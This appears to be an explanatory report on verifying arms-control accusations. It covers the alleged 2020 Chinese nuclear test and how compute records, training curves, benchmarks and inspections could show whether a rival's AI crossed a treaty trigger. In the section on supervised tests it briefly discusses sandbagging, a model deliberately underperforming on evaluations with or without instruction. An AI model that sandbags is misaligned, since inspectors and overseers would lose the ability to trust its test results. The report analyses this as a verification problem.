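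Two jolts so close together in time can come from an underground explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity, or from earthquakes, according to Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026). An explosion and its collapse would happen in the same place, but the coordinates that the CTBTO published are about 60 kilometres apart, and Osugi puts them well over 100 kilometres from the test site. These distances would be strong evidence against a test if the coordinates were precise, but signals this weak can be located only roughly.

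Seismologists at the Norwegian foundation NORSAR found some support for the American view. An explosion pushes rock outwards and makes strong compressional waves, whereas in an earthquake rock slides and usually produces stronger shear waves. Liang reports that the signal of 22 June had strong compressional waves. But small earthquakes can look the same when only one good station records them, and NORSAR had only one, in Kazakhstan. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, told Brumfiel that the event could still have been natural.

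Small tremors are also common in this region. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) reprocessed the network's data for a wide area around Lop Nur from 21 to 23 June, looking for signals that resemble those of known past events. The network's official bulletin listed one event there. Kitov's method found 30, twelve of them on the 22nd. Two thirds fell between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC, and Kitov thought most came from open-pit mining and other industry. Analysts have not confirmed these automatic detections, and Kitov did not discuss the 09:18 event. But with so many small disturbances, a tremor on the right day is weak evidence unless something else distinguishes it.

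Satellite images did not settle the matter either. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They called the result inconclusive because China could have tested elsewhere on the large site, or in a tunnel that showed no activity on the surface.

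### How much could a cavity hide?

DiNanno said that China had hidden its testing by "decoupling", which means exploding the device inside a large underground cavity. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock and sends out strong waves. In a big enough cavity, the gas spreads out before it reaches the walls and pushes on them much more gently, so distant stations record a smaller signal. The United States and the Soviet Union both tried it, and the American Sterling test was inside a salt dome in Mississippi.

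According to Osugi, NORSAR estimated that the 2020 signal matched an explosion of 3 to 15 tonnes, assuming no decoupling. (Dando told Brumfiel perhaps tens of tons.) The real size of a hidden test would be that estimate multiplied by the decoupling factor, which is how many times smaller decoupling makes the explosion look. The table shows the results for the factors that Kitov gives for tunnels and those that Liang quotes from a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences.

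| Type of cavity | Decoupling factor | Possible real yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3–15 tonnes |
| Long and narrow, like a tunnel | 5–10 | 15–150 tonnes |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20–40 | 60–600 tonnes |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 | 210–1,050 tonnes |

The same signal therefore fits anything from 3 tonnes to about a kiloton. The American government has not given a yield for the 2020 test, so no measurement of the signal could contradict the accusation. Decoupling also lets an accuser attribute a weak signal to good concealment, much as American officials did with empty Iraqi sites in 2002.

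A decoupled test should still leave other traces. Kitov estimates that hiding a one-kiloton explosion takes a cavity about 20 metres in radius. Digging it would leave workers with about 33,500 cubic metres of rock to dispose of. Kitov also notes that vaporised material can escape through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test, while thick salt can seal it in. Rodgers and Bermudez think that Lop Nur suits decoupling because China built it in a salt lake, but Liang reports that China's past tests there took place in granite and other rock. Osugi notes that nobody has announced finding radioactive particles or gases from the alleged test.

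### Unproven, and difficult to test now

There are reasons to take the charge seriously. China has dug at least one new tunnel at the site and expanded its housing and equipment areas. It has carried out only 45 known tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States, so it would learn a lot from each new one. TWZ reported that the State Department complained in June 2020 that China often blocked data from its own monitoring stations. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment, told Brumfiel that the American claim might rest on secret intelligence.

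But a government can choose which secrets it publishes. Richard Weitz of the Hudson Institute, the think tank where Yeaw spoke, wrote that Washington had released "select intelligence data". China calls the charge groundless and a pretext for new American tests. American officials could also be mistaken. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) notes that in 1997 the CIA at first mistook an earthquake for a Russian test. It adds that this time analysts might have misread a large conventional explosion, or a small experiment of the kind the test ban allows, which stops short of a chain reaction.

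The test ban treaty would let a state that suspects a test ask for an explanation, either directly or through the CTBTO. The state could also request an on-site inspection, in which an international team searches the area around the suspected explosion. The CTBTO said that members can use these measures only once the treaty enters into force, which requires nine more of the 44 countries on a fixed list to ratify it. The United States and China are both among the nine, so ratification by either would help but would not be enough to bring the treaty into force.

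An inspection now would come very late. Inspectors look for radioactive gases that seep up from an explosion, such as argon-37, which has a half-life of 35 days. DiNanno spoke 2,055 days after the alleged test, or more than 58 half-lives, when practically no argon-37 would have been left. Inspectors could still drill for longer-lived debris, but only if they knew where to drill, and the seismic estimates of the location are poor. A request in July 2020 would have given them a far better chance.

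They might also have disagreed about what they were looking for. Washington says the treaty bans any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction. According to Liang, the negotiators all understood it that way, but Rodgers and Bermudez point out that the treaty does not define a nuclear test, so a government could accept every measurement of a very small test and still deny a breach.

According to Говорит Москва, a Moscow radio station, Washington pressed Beijing to answer the charge at meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, and Beijing denied testing. The Wall Street Journal reported these talks in September. The two governments planned another round in October and were discussing new ways to verify compliance. On 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear blasts (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted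 experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). The explosion, in a tunnel, imitated a decoupled test (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026).

CNN reported in October that the US and China had discussed reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. China suggested the visits first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The Chinese news site Guancha added that the talks were informal and covered test sites, and that Reuters could not confirm the report. China's foreign ministry then denied discussing such visits, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti. No visit has been announced.

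### Why two of the accusations could be tested

| | Kumchang-ri | "Dirty bomb" | Biological laboratories | Alleged Chinese test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuser and accused | United States, North Korea | Russia, Ukraine | Russia, Ukraine | United States, China |
| Access | An American team, after a bargain | The IAEA, by invitation | None | None |
| Speed | Nine months to the first visit | Eleven days to a finding | Nearly eight months to a failed vote | Charge made over five years after the event |
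| Finding | Empty tunnels, unsuitable for a reactor | No undeclared nuclear material at three sites | No inspection finding | Cause of the signal unknown |
| Accuser's response | Accepted it, with reservations | Kept the charge | Kept the charge | Keeps the charge |

In both cases that visitors tested, the accusers had named a place. That was not enough on its own, since Russia also named biological laboratories and no visit tested that accusation. Russia's nuclear complaint differed from its biological one because the IAEA already existed, had an account of Ukraine's nuclear material and could accept an invitation within a day. There was no such body for Kumchang-ri, and Washington obtained access only because North Korea wanted the fuel oil and food enough to bargain.

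The evidence also has to last until inspectors arrive. The shape of a tunnel survived nine months of negotiation, but radioactive gas from a test in 2020 would have decayed within a year or two. A government that waits five years to make an accusation may have good reasons, such as protecting a source, but it gives up its best chance of proving it.

None of these conditions made the accuser accept the result. The United States accepted the findings at Kumchang-ri when it wanted its deal with North Korea to survive, while Russia was at war with Ukraine and had nothing to gain from admitting a mistake. The accused governments' behaviour was also a poor guide to the truth. Ukraine agreed to inspection within a day and North Korea held out for months, yet inspectors found neither what Russia had alleged in Ukraine nor the reactor American officials had feared in North Korea.

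## What evidence could show that a rival's AI crossed a trigger?

Inspecting the tunnels at Kumchang-ri resolved the American charge because a reactor needs a space of a certain size and shape. A model that can automate AI research needs no special building. It runs on the same chips as a model that writes advertisements, and a copy of it fits on a few disks. An accuser would have to rely on other signs, such as what people at the laboratory say, the laboratory's electricity use and training records, and the model's test results. The evidence that foreigners can get most easily is the weakest, and the accused state controls most of the rest.

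### Boasts and leaks

Companies announce new abilities to sell models, and they choose which results to publish. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, gives its score as 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, also gives 62.7% for a different setup. A foreign government that cited only the announcement would mislead people even if it quoted accurately.

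Some boasts about AI capabilities are true. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported a large jump in hacking ability and started a programme worth over $100 million to help secure important software before others had such a model. Sceptics said the company was exaggerating, and outside testers took about two months to find out how far the sceptics were right.

A leak can reveal more than an announcement because an insider may know about systems the company has kept secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls whistleblower programmes and staff interviews "likely to be effective". But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) rates whistleblower programmes as ready to use but their effectiveness as unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they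 are. The second view is more convincing for a state determined to cheat, since it can confine the secret to a few trusted people.

An insider can also exaggerate or lie. Curveball's false account of Iraq's mobile laboratories was detailed and technically plausible, and a dismissed engineer could invent an equally plausible story about a secret model.

Baker and colleagues note that outsiders also have trouble checking intercepted messages and other intelligence.

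### Power and chips seen from outside

Analysts can estimate how many chips a data centre holds from satellite photographs of the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines, and the accused cannot easily hide a very large data centre. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues think such tools help a state understand broadly what another is doing, including its investment in computing and power. But they judge one-sided monitoring to be of limited use for checking compliance with rules on computation, because states cannot reliably get detailed knowledge of what each other's computers are doing.

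The number of chips is evidence of how much computation a laboratory could have done. To estimate how much went into one model, the analyst must also guess what share of the chips' time was spent training it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that satellite images suggest 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second. Over 100 days they could perform about 8.6 × 10^26 operations. If the laboratory spent a tenth of that time on the training run and the rest on serving customers and trying out ideas, training took about 8.6 × 10^25 operations. An accuser who counted the chips correctly but assumed they all worked only on that model would overstate its training computation tenfold.

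Outside estimates can overstate training compute. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of these models' training compute had typically been too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same that day, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish added that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms and that a 10^26 threshold could miss capable models. Since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for regulating large developers.

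Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the figure, and under a treaty with a compute threshold any developer would have a reason to report a low one. But here the company had little to gain. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the number would put it at some disadvantage to competitors, and he expected the lower threshold to cover more of its own models than most other developers'.

The statement covers most of the models, but the exceptions may be the ones that matter. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for proposals that rely on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it was consistent with the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26, which could be true even if backslashN is right.

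Evidence gathered from outside a country also has gaps. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that secret data centres may be hard to find. Developers are also learning to split a training run between distant sites, so several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together do training that used to require one very large building. If a state is trying to disguise the work, it is difficult, according to the study, to tell from power use alone whether chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. The study therefore proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for buildings.

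### Training records

A laboratory's own records are much better evidence of how it made a model, because they show how many chips it used, for how long, and how quickly the model learned.

One useful record is the loss from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of text. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. Researchers often convert it into perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely fragments, so a lower perplexity means better predictions.

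In November 2026 OpenAI published perplexity figures for 13 of its models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post from the testing organisation METR, reports that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. An intelligence service that obtained such a curve from a foreign laboratory would have good evidence that something important had changed there.

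A model's perplexity would not show whether it had crossed a trigger, because nobody has worked out which perplexity corresponds to the ability to automate AI research. Kaplan points out that the figure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase, so another laboratory's number would not be comparable.

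A developer could also manipulate a model's perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would give almost no probability to any "Z" in the test text, so its perplexity would look poor even though its abilities had hardly changed. They still think a limit on perplexity would be better than none.

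Records of chip use are harder to manipulate because chips are physical objects that someone can count. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing by purpose, user, chip type and model. They say that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but that extra audits could hold the error to about 6%.

That would be impressive accuracy, but if 6% of a 100,000-chip fleet did undeclared work for a year, at 10^15 operations a second per chip, those chips would still perform about 1.9 × 10^26 operations. That is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took.

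The accused state controls the records of its declared AI work and could forge them. Inspectors could rerun part of that work and check whether the results match, but they would need a computer that both sides trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order".

### Why capability is harder to measure than compute

The number of chips a laboratory has and the hours they run limit how many operations it can have used on any model. A state accused of crossing a compute threshold can therefore, in principle, clear itself by accounting for enough of its chip-hours that too few remain for a forbidden run.

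A capability test shows only the minimum a model can do. If a model runs a research project alone, it has that ability, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may have given it poor tools. A hundred failures make poor tools a less likely explanation without ruling it out. Harack and colleagues discuss this uneven burden of proof for negative claims among the main challenges of verifying AI agreements. An innocent state would find it hard to clear itself, because no test can show that its model would fail with every set of tools that anyone might build.

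Tests for automated AI research are also hard to calibrate. American seismologists could correct their error about Soviet nuclear tests by comparing explosions of known yield from several places. AI testers cannot check their test against a model agreed to have the ability, because the trigger is meant to stop work at about the point where the first such model appears.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Open Philanthropy, an American funder, had warned in early 2025 that agreements to stop if a model can do a certain thing depend on accurate tests, and that the tests were "not on track" for that role. By contrast, nuclear weapons inspectors can rely on physical measurements that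 other experts can confirm, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

### Tests of a released model

Once a company sells access to a model, outsiders can test it on research tasks instead of inferring its abilities from chips or charts. Results from several independent testers are much stronger evidence than any of the signs above, but they apply only to the model on sale. The company may be withholding a better one, as Anthropic did for a time with Mythos Preview.

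The developer of a closed model keeps control of it, and can refuse customers suspected of working for a foreign government, train the model to decline dangerous tasks, or replace it with another version under the same name. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer gives up that control. Testers in any country can run the same file, remove its refusals and repeat one another's work years later. If Washington based an accusation against a Chinese developer on such a model, laboratories in Beijing or Paris could repeat the test on the same file. The American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, and its developer could not have changed those weights afterwards.

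Testers with the same file can get very different results depending on how they elicit the model's abilities. OpenAI found this in July 2026, when its GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3 although it had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. The official setup did not let the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes turning on one setting that kept this reasoning and another that condensed long conversations so that the model did not lose track. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved more than the first.

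Later models show the same gap. ARC Prize's standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves, while an adapted setup keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. On the adapted setup it scored 99.9%, and the run cost $19,000 instead of $26,000. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in November, but only on the adapted setup (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

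Suppose a treaty set a trigger at 80% on this test. Without either side lying, the accuser would report 100%, above the trigger, and the accused would report 70.3%, below it.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the earlier 99.9% score to the test setup, or harness. That objection is fair when a harness contains hints about the task, because the score then partly measures what the engineers know. But according to ARC Prize, the adapted harness added only memory, which anyone who wanted to misuse the model would switch on. The higher score is therefore the better guide to whether the model can do what a trigger describes.

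A rule of always accepting the highest score would tend to overstate a model's capability. If twenty teams test the same model, the best result will come partly from luck, just as the highest of twenty seismic estimates will usually be too high.

Scores also depend on how many attempts a test allows. Some tests count a task as solved only if the model succeeds on its first attempt, and others if it succeeds at least once in 8 or 16 attempts. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would score about 20% under the first rule and about 97% (1 − 0.8^16) when allowed 16 attempts, and a government could honestly report either number.

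### What testing showed about Mythos Preview

The dispute about Claude Mythos Preview is a useful test case for judging accusations against a rival, because many outsiders tried to establish whether the model had made a dangerous jump in capability. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published by the research institute Epoch AI on 11 June 2026, collected the public evidence and combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index.

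Epoch AI found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting known software weaknesses, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The first model's leap was real, but its size was too uncertain to show whether it had crossed a treaty trigger set between three and thirteen months ahead of the trend.

Some of the sceptics had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, not the much stronger one that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April. The early version was about as good as GPT-5.5, so people who had seen only its results reasonably concluded that there was no leap. An accuser could make the reverse mistake and attribute the results of a laboratory's best internal version to the model the laboratory actually uses.

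Several of the tests were also so easy that both models scored close to the maximum, which hid the difference between them. The highest achievable score is often below 100%, because some tasks are faulty or impossible. ExploitGym is a test built on 898 real software weaknesses, and its developers estimate that only 60% to 70% of the tasks have a solution. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as full marks, and on that estimate no model could reach a trigger set at 75%.

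The model's other claimed skill, finding unknown weaknesses, was much harder to judge. Across 21 large organisations, reports of serious weaknesses were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase suggests a new ability but doesn't prove it, because Anthropic's programme offered up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same faults if someone had spent that much on them. The security company AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the weaknesses Anthropic had advertised.

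The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, found only one minor weakness using Mythos Preview, plus four false positives. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at this work but that earlier models already were too. A government that saw only the spike in reports could easily have announced a breakthrough.

### Supervised tests of an unreleased model

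The best evidence would come from independent testers working directly with the model that worries the accuser. There is a precedent between friendly countries, since Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview while Anthropic was restricting access to it. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. According to Epoch AI, the model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts at one of these simulations, and no other model had done so in ten attempts.

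If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts about a third of the time. If a treaty's trigger depended on such a test, inspectors would need many more attempts before they could report a result either way, and each attempt takes time and money.

The tests went smoothly because Anthropic wanted them. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also promises to embed outside evaluators, with access like that of its own risk teams. They would monitor how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, which is the closest published measurement to a trigger set at automated AI research. An accused government might be less willing to give outsiders this access.

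Even under an agreement, the host would control the building, the chips and the model unless the rules said otherwise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how the host could give inspectors the wrong model, such as a weakened one, and how either side could steal the other's secrets during the test. Modern chips have sealed areas that run only code both sides have approved, which would help with both problems, but according to the paper, existing chips probably could not resist a determined state.

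Tests could give the wrong result even if inspectors had the right model and good security. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, among the unsolved problems of testing models. An accused government might train its model to fail certain tests, or the model might underperform without instruction. Inspectors who found no dangerous ability would have to show that they had tried hard enough to find it.

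### How verification studies rate the methods

The table's ratings for inspectors who count chips and for tests in sealed areas come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and the rest come from Baker and colleagues.

| Method | In its favour | Against it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Simple, with precedents | Depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices | Ready now |
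| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well accomplices lie | Needs little preparation |
| National intelligence | A state can act alone | Third parties cannot easily check it | In use already |
| Inspectors who count chips | Needs no new technology | Needs access, and secret data centres are hard to find | Could start at once |
| Devices that read the traffic between chips | Could work with existing chips | Technical, logistical and security problems | Needs development |
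| Power sensors and partial reruns of declared work | Could work with existing chips | Unsolved technical problems, and both sides must trust the computers | Needs development |
| Security features inside the chips | Clearest view of what the chips did | Severe security problems, and owners might have to replace chips | Needs development |
| Model tests in a sealed area of a chip | Protects both sides' secrets | Existing chips may not resist a state, and the science of testing is young | Basic versions soon |

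Most of these methods show how a laboratory used its chips and would help with a compute threshold. Only the last is mainly about what a model can do, although informants and staff may know that too. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data centres are impossible to verify today but could be verified after five years of serious effort. They do not predict the same for capability tests.

Baker and colleagues rate six methods in words, calling the effectiveness of several "unclear", and give no detection rate or false alarm rate for any of them. For a compute method, engineers could measure both rates by having one team hide a training run and another look for it. For a capability test, the false alarm rate would be hard to estimate because the models available as controls would mostly be old and weak, while the dangerous false alarms come from strong models just below the trigger. The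 detection rate would be even harder to estimate, because nobody has a model known to have crossed the trigger.

### What a false alarm rate does to an accusation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose outsiders think there is a 5% chance that a state has crossed a trigger. Its rival would accuse it in 90% of the cases where it had done so, and in 60% of those where it had not, because the rival gains from a halt either way. The chance that an accusation is true is then:

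(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.60) = 0.045 / 0.615 ≈ 7%

The accusation has moved the chance only from 5% to about 7%, because the rival would very often have made it anyway.

Now an independent team tests the accused model. The test detects 80% of real crossings and gives a false alarm for 10% of models that have not crossed the trigger. The effect is easiest to follow across 10,000 such situations.

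| | Trigger crossed | Trigger not crossed |
|---|---|---|
| All situations | 500 | 9,500 |
| Rival makes the accusation | 450 | 5,700 |
| Test is positive | 360 | 570 |
| Test is negative | 90 | 5,130 |

Of 930 positive tests, 360, or about 39%, come from a real crossing. Of 5,220 negative tests, 90, or about 2%, come from a state that has crossed the trigger, so a negative result nearly clears the accused. A positive result is serious, but the accused is still more likely to be innocent than guilty. A minister who had heard that the test "catches 80% of violations" might not realise this.

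A test that caught every violation would raise the chance of guilt after a positive result from 39% to only 44%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it from 39% to 86%. Inspectors who fear missing a violation will tend to lower the threshold for a positive result, as the American panel did in 1977 when it halved the correction for Soviet rock. If the test then caught 95% of violations but also flagged 30% of innocent states, the chance of guilt after a positive result would fall to about 20%.

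The accuser's habits matter as much as the test. Suppose the accuser made false accusations in only 6% of the cases where no trigger had been crossed. Its accusation alone would raise the chance that the trigger was crossed from 5% to 44%, and a positive result on the original test, with its 10% false alarm rate, would raise it to 86%. The habitual accuser could reach 86% only with a test that had a 1% false alarm rate.

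## How could an AI agreement test a disputed accusation?

Suppose that Country A and Country B belong to an agreement with a capability trigger. A accuses B of using an undeclared building to secretly train a model that automates AI research, and B denies it. Existing treaties and published drafts have rules for most of the steps that could follow, from the first private question to the final report. But negotiators wrote the treaty rules for chemicals and nuclear explosions, and some would work badly in a data center.

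### Asking in private

A could begin by asking B privately what the building is for. If A has made an honest mistake, B can explain that the chips serve a film studio or a bank before either government has committed itself in public. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state has ten days to answer such a question. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not in force, would allow 48 hours. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires B to acknowledge the question within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. They took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention and halved its ten-day limit because AI changes quickly.

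Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports on a workshop where 28 experts from eight countries worked through a fictional case. They noted that asking the accused state privately before requesting an inspection could give a violator time to remove evidence, but that many governments would see a request without this step as a "slap in the face".

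Governments also disagree about whether a state must consult before it requests an inspection. China, Iran and Russia have argued that it must exhaust all consultations first, according to Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The European Union replied that the convention says only that states "should" consult first, and that negotiators had replaced an earlier "shall". An AI agreement that included China would have to settle this in its text. Otherwise B could spend weeks arguing that A's request had come too early.

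In the draft, other countries may watch the site and check what leaves it only after the council has called for an inspection, so B could have five days or more to remove evidence. To reduce this risk, the drafters could oblige B to preserve its computing and power records as soon as it receives A's question. They could also require declared data centres to regularly deposit sealed copies of their records with the inspecting body. A secret data centre would have deposited no records, but B's electricity company and equipment suppliers would have some. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres contain many specialised components besides AI chips, so suppliers' documents could help to reveal a hidden site.

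### Who can stop a visit

If B's answer does not satisfy A, A can request a challenge inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all Executive Council members vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. The accuser and the accused may not vote. Abstaining or being absent has the same effect as voting for the inspection, so if A and B both sit on the council, nine other members can guarantee it by not voting. The experts at the workshop thought a vote to stop an inspection was extremely unlikely.

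The accuser doesn't need much evidence either. It must state a "concern" and supply appropriate information, but the treaty sets no standard of proof and the accuser doesn't have to name its sources.

The test ban treaty is stricter. At least 30 of its council's 51 members would have to vote for an inspection, within 96 hours of the request. The request would have to rest on data from the monitoring network or technical information that a state had gathered itself, so an informant's account would not be enough.

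The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty has two versions, both of which limit computation, but their inspection procedure could also be used for a capability trigger. A country must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the treaty council calling for an inspection, the accuser and the accused must both approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. The versions differ on how the council approves a visit. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published by If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book about superintelligence, the council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decides by majority vote. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council begins with only the United States and China and must agree unanimously. Neither version bars the accuser or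 the accused from voting.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test ban treaty (not in force) | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer a private question | 10 days | 48 hours | 5 days | 5 days |
| Size of council | 41 | 51 | 15 | 2 at first |
| When a visit goes ahead | Unless 31 members vote to stop it | If 30 members approve | If 8 members approve | If every member approves |
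| Deadline for access | 108 hours after the team reaches the country | Team arrives within 6 days of the request | 24 hours after the council's call | 24 hours after the council's call |

If the United States accuses China under the consensus rule, China can veto an inspection whether the accusation is true or false. The United States could also veto an inspection that China requested to clear its name, blocking a visit that might show the accusation was false. China could still invite inspectors, but without the authority of the agreement. A third country would be much less protected. If Washington and Beijing both wanted to inspect it, nobody else on the initial council could object.

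Scher and colleagues chose this design because they doubt that any agreement could work without both countries. They want each country to run its own verification and receive everything the technical body learns. Inspectors from both would also have to approve every training run above the lower compute threshold. These checks would make challenge inspections less important at declared sites, but the accusation against B concerns an undeclared one. An accuser whose request failed might turn to the draft's clause on protective actions, which lets a state with "credible evidence" go as far as sabotage or force.

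Under the majority rule neither country has a veto, but the result would depend on alliances. Two of the UN Security Council's 15 members voted for Russia's proposal to investigate Ukrainian laboratories, and three voted against it. With the same votes in the draft's council, a request would fail under the majority rule but succeed under the chemical treaty's rule, because stopping it would take 12 votes. Under the chemical treaty's rule, Ukraine would have had to admit inspectors over a charge with almost no support, but it could also have received an official finding.

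That trade is often a good one for an innocent state. An accuser who wants sanctions or a halt has reason to fear a visit, because inspectors may find nothing. Blocking the request spares the accuser that risk and leaves the accused under suspicion. Refusal should be reserved for an accuser who invents a charge to see inside a rival's laboratory. The chemical treaty's rule, with both parties excluded from the vote, is therefore the best of the four for testing false accusations, provided that the visit reveals few of the accused state's secrets.

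### Why nobody has asked for one

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, and no state has ever used its right to request a challenge inspection. In 2002 the United States was accusing Iran of violating the treaty and Cuba was accusing the United States of violating it at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser asked for an inspection. In 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed targets in Syria, including a research centre at Barzah, near Damascus. Greengarden argues that Washington should have requested a challenge inspection there instead. OPCW inspectors had visited Barzah twice in 2017 under another arrangement and had reported nothing inconsistent with the treaty, but Syria had known about the first visit more than five weeks in advance.

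Several fears discourage states from requesting an inspection. The accused may ask to inspect the accuser in return. The accuser has to give the inspectors enough intelligence to be useful, and the experts at the 2002 workshop expected anything that reached the council to leak. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused will say they proved its innocence. The experts also thought that a real violator would turn the team away rather than let it find filled munitions, because a refusal would do it less harm. An accuser who is right can therefore expect a refusal or an inconclusive report. States have been especially reluctant to request an inspection when the suspect has a great power as a patron, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari.

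The right to request a challenge inspection has also become harder to use because no government has ever used it. The negotiators meant these inspections to be a normal supplement to routine visits, but the first one would now be a diplomatic event. Workshop participants would have liked one or two a year, so that governments got used to them, and some suggested requesting one simply to exercise the mechanism. Tucker's report also warns that an unfounded request could damage the treaty as much as a lack of requests.

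Truthful accusers have most of these fears, but a government that knows its charge is false has the most reason to fear that inspectors will find nothing. It can avoid that risk by accusing its rival at a press conference and never requesting an inspection. It could still do so under an AI agreement that merely copied the chemical treaty's procedure.

### Inspections without an accuser

Arms control researchers Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University propose that some inspections should start automatically. A global network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, and a sufficiently unusual reading would trigger a visit without any state having to make an accusation. They base their wider design on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. Under those treaties, inspectors who work for a treaty organisation use remote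 monitoring eight or nine times as often as inspectors whom the parties send to each other. This is good evidence that continuous monitoring is practical, but it does not show that an automatic trigger for visits would work.

The proposal would remove much of what discourages honest accusers, because they would not have to reveal a source or fear retaliation. Visits would also carry less stigma, because innocent data centres would receive them too.

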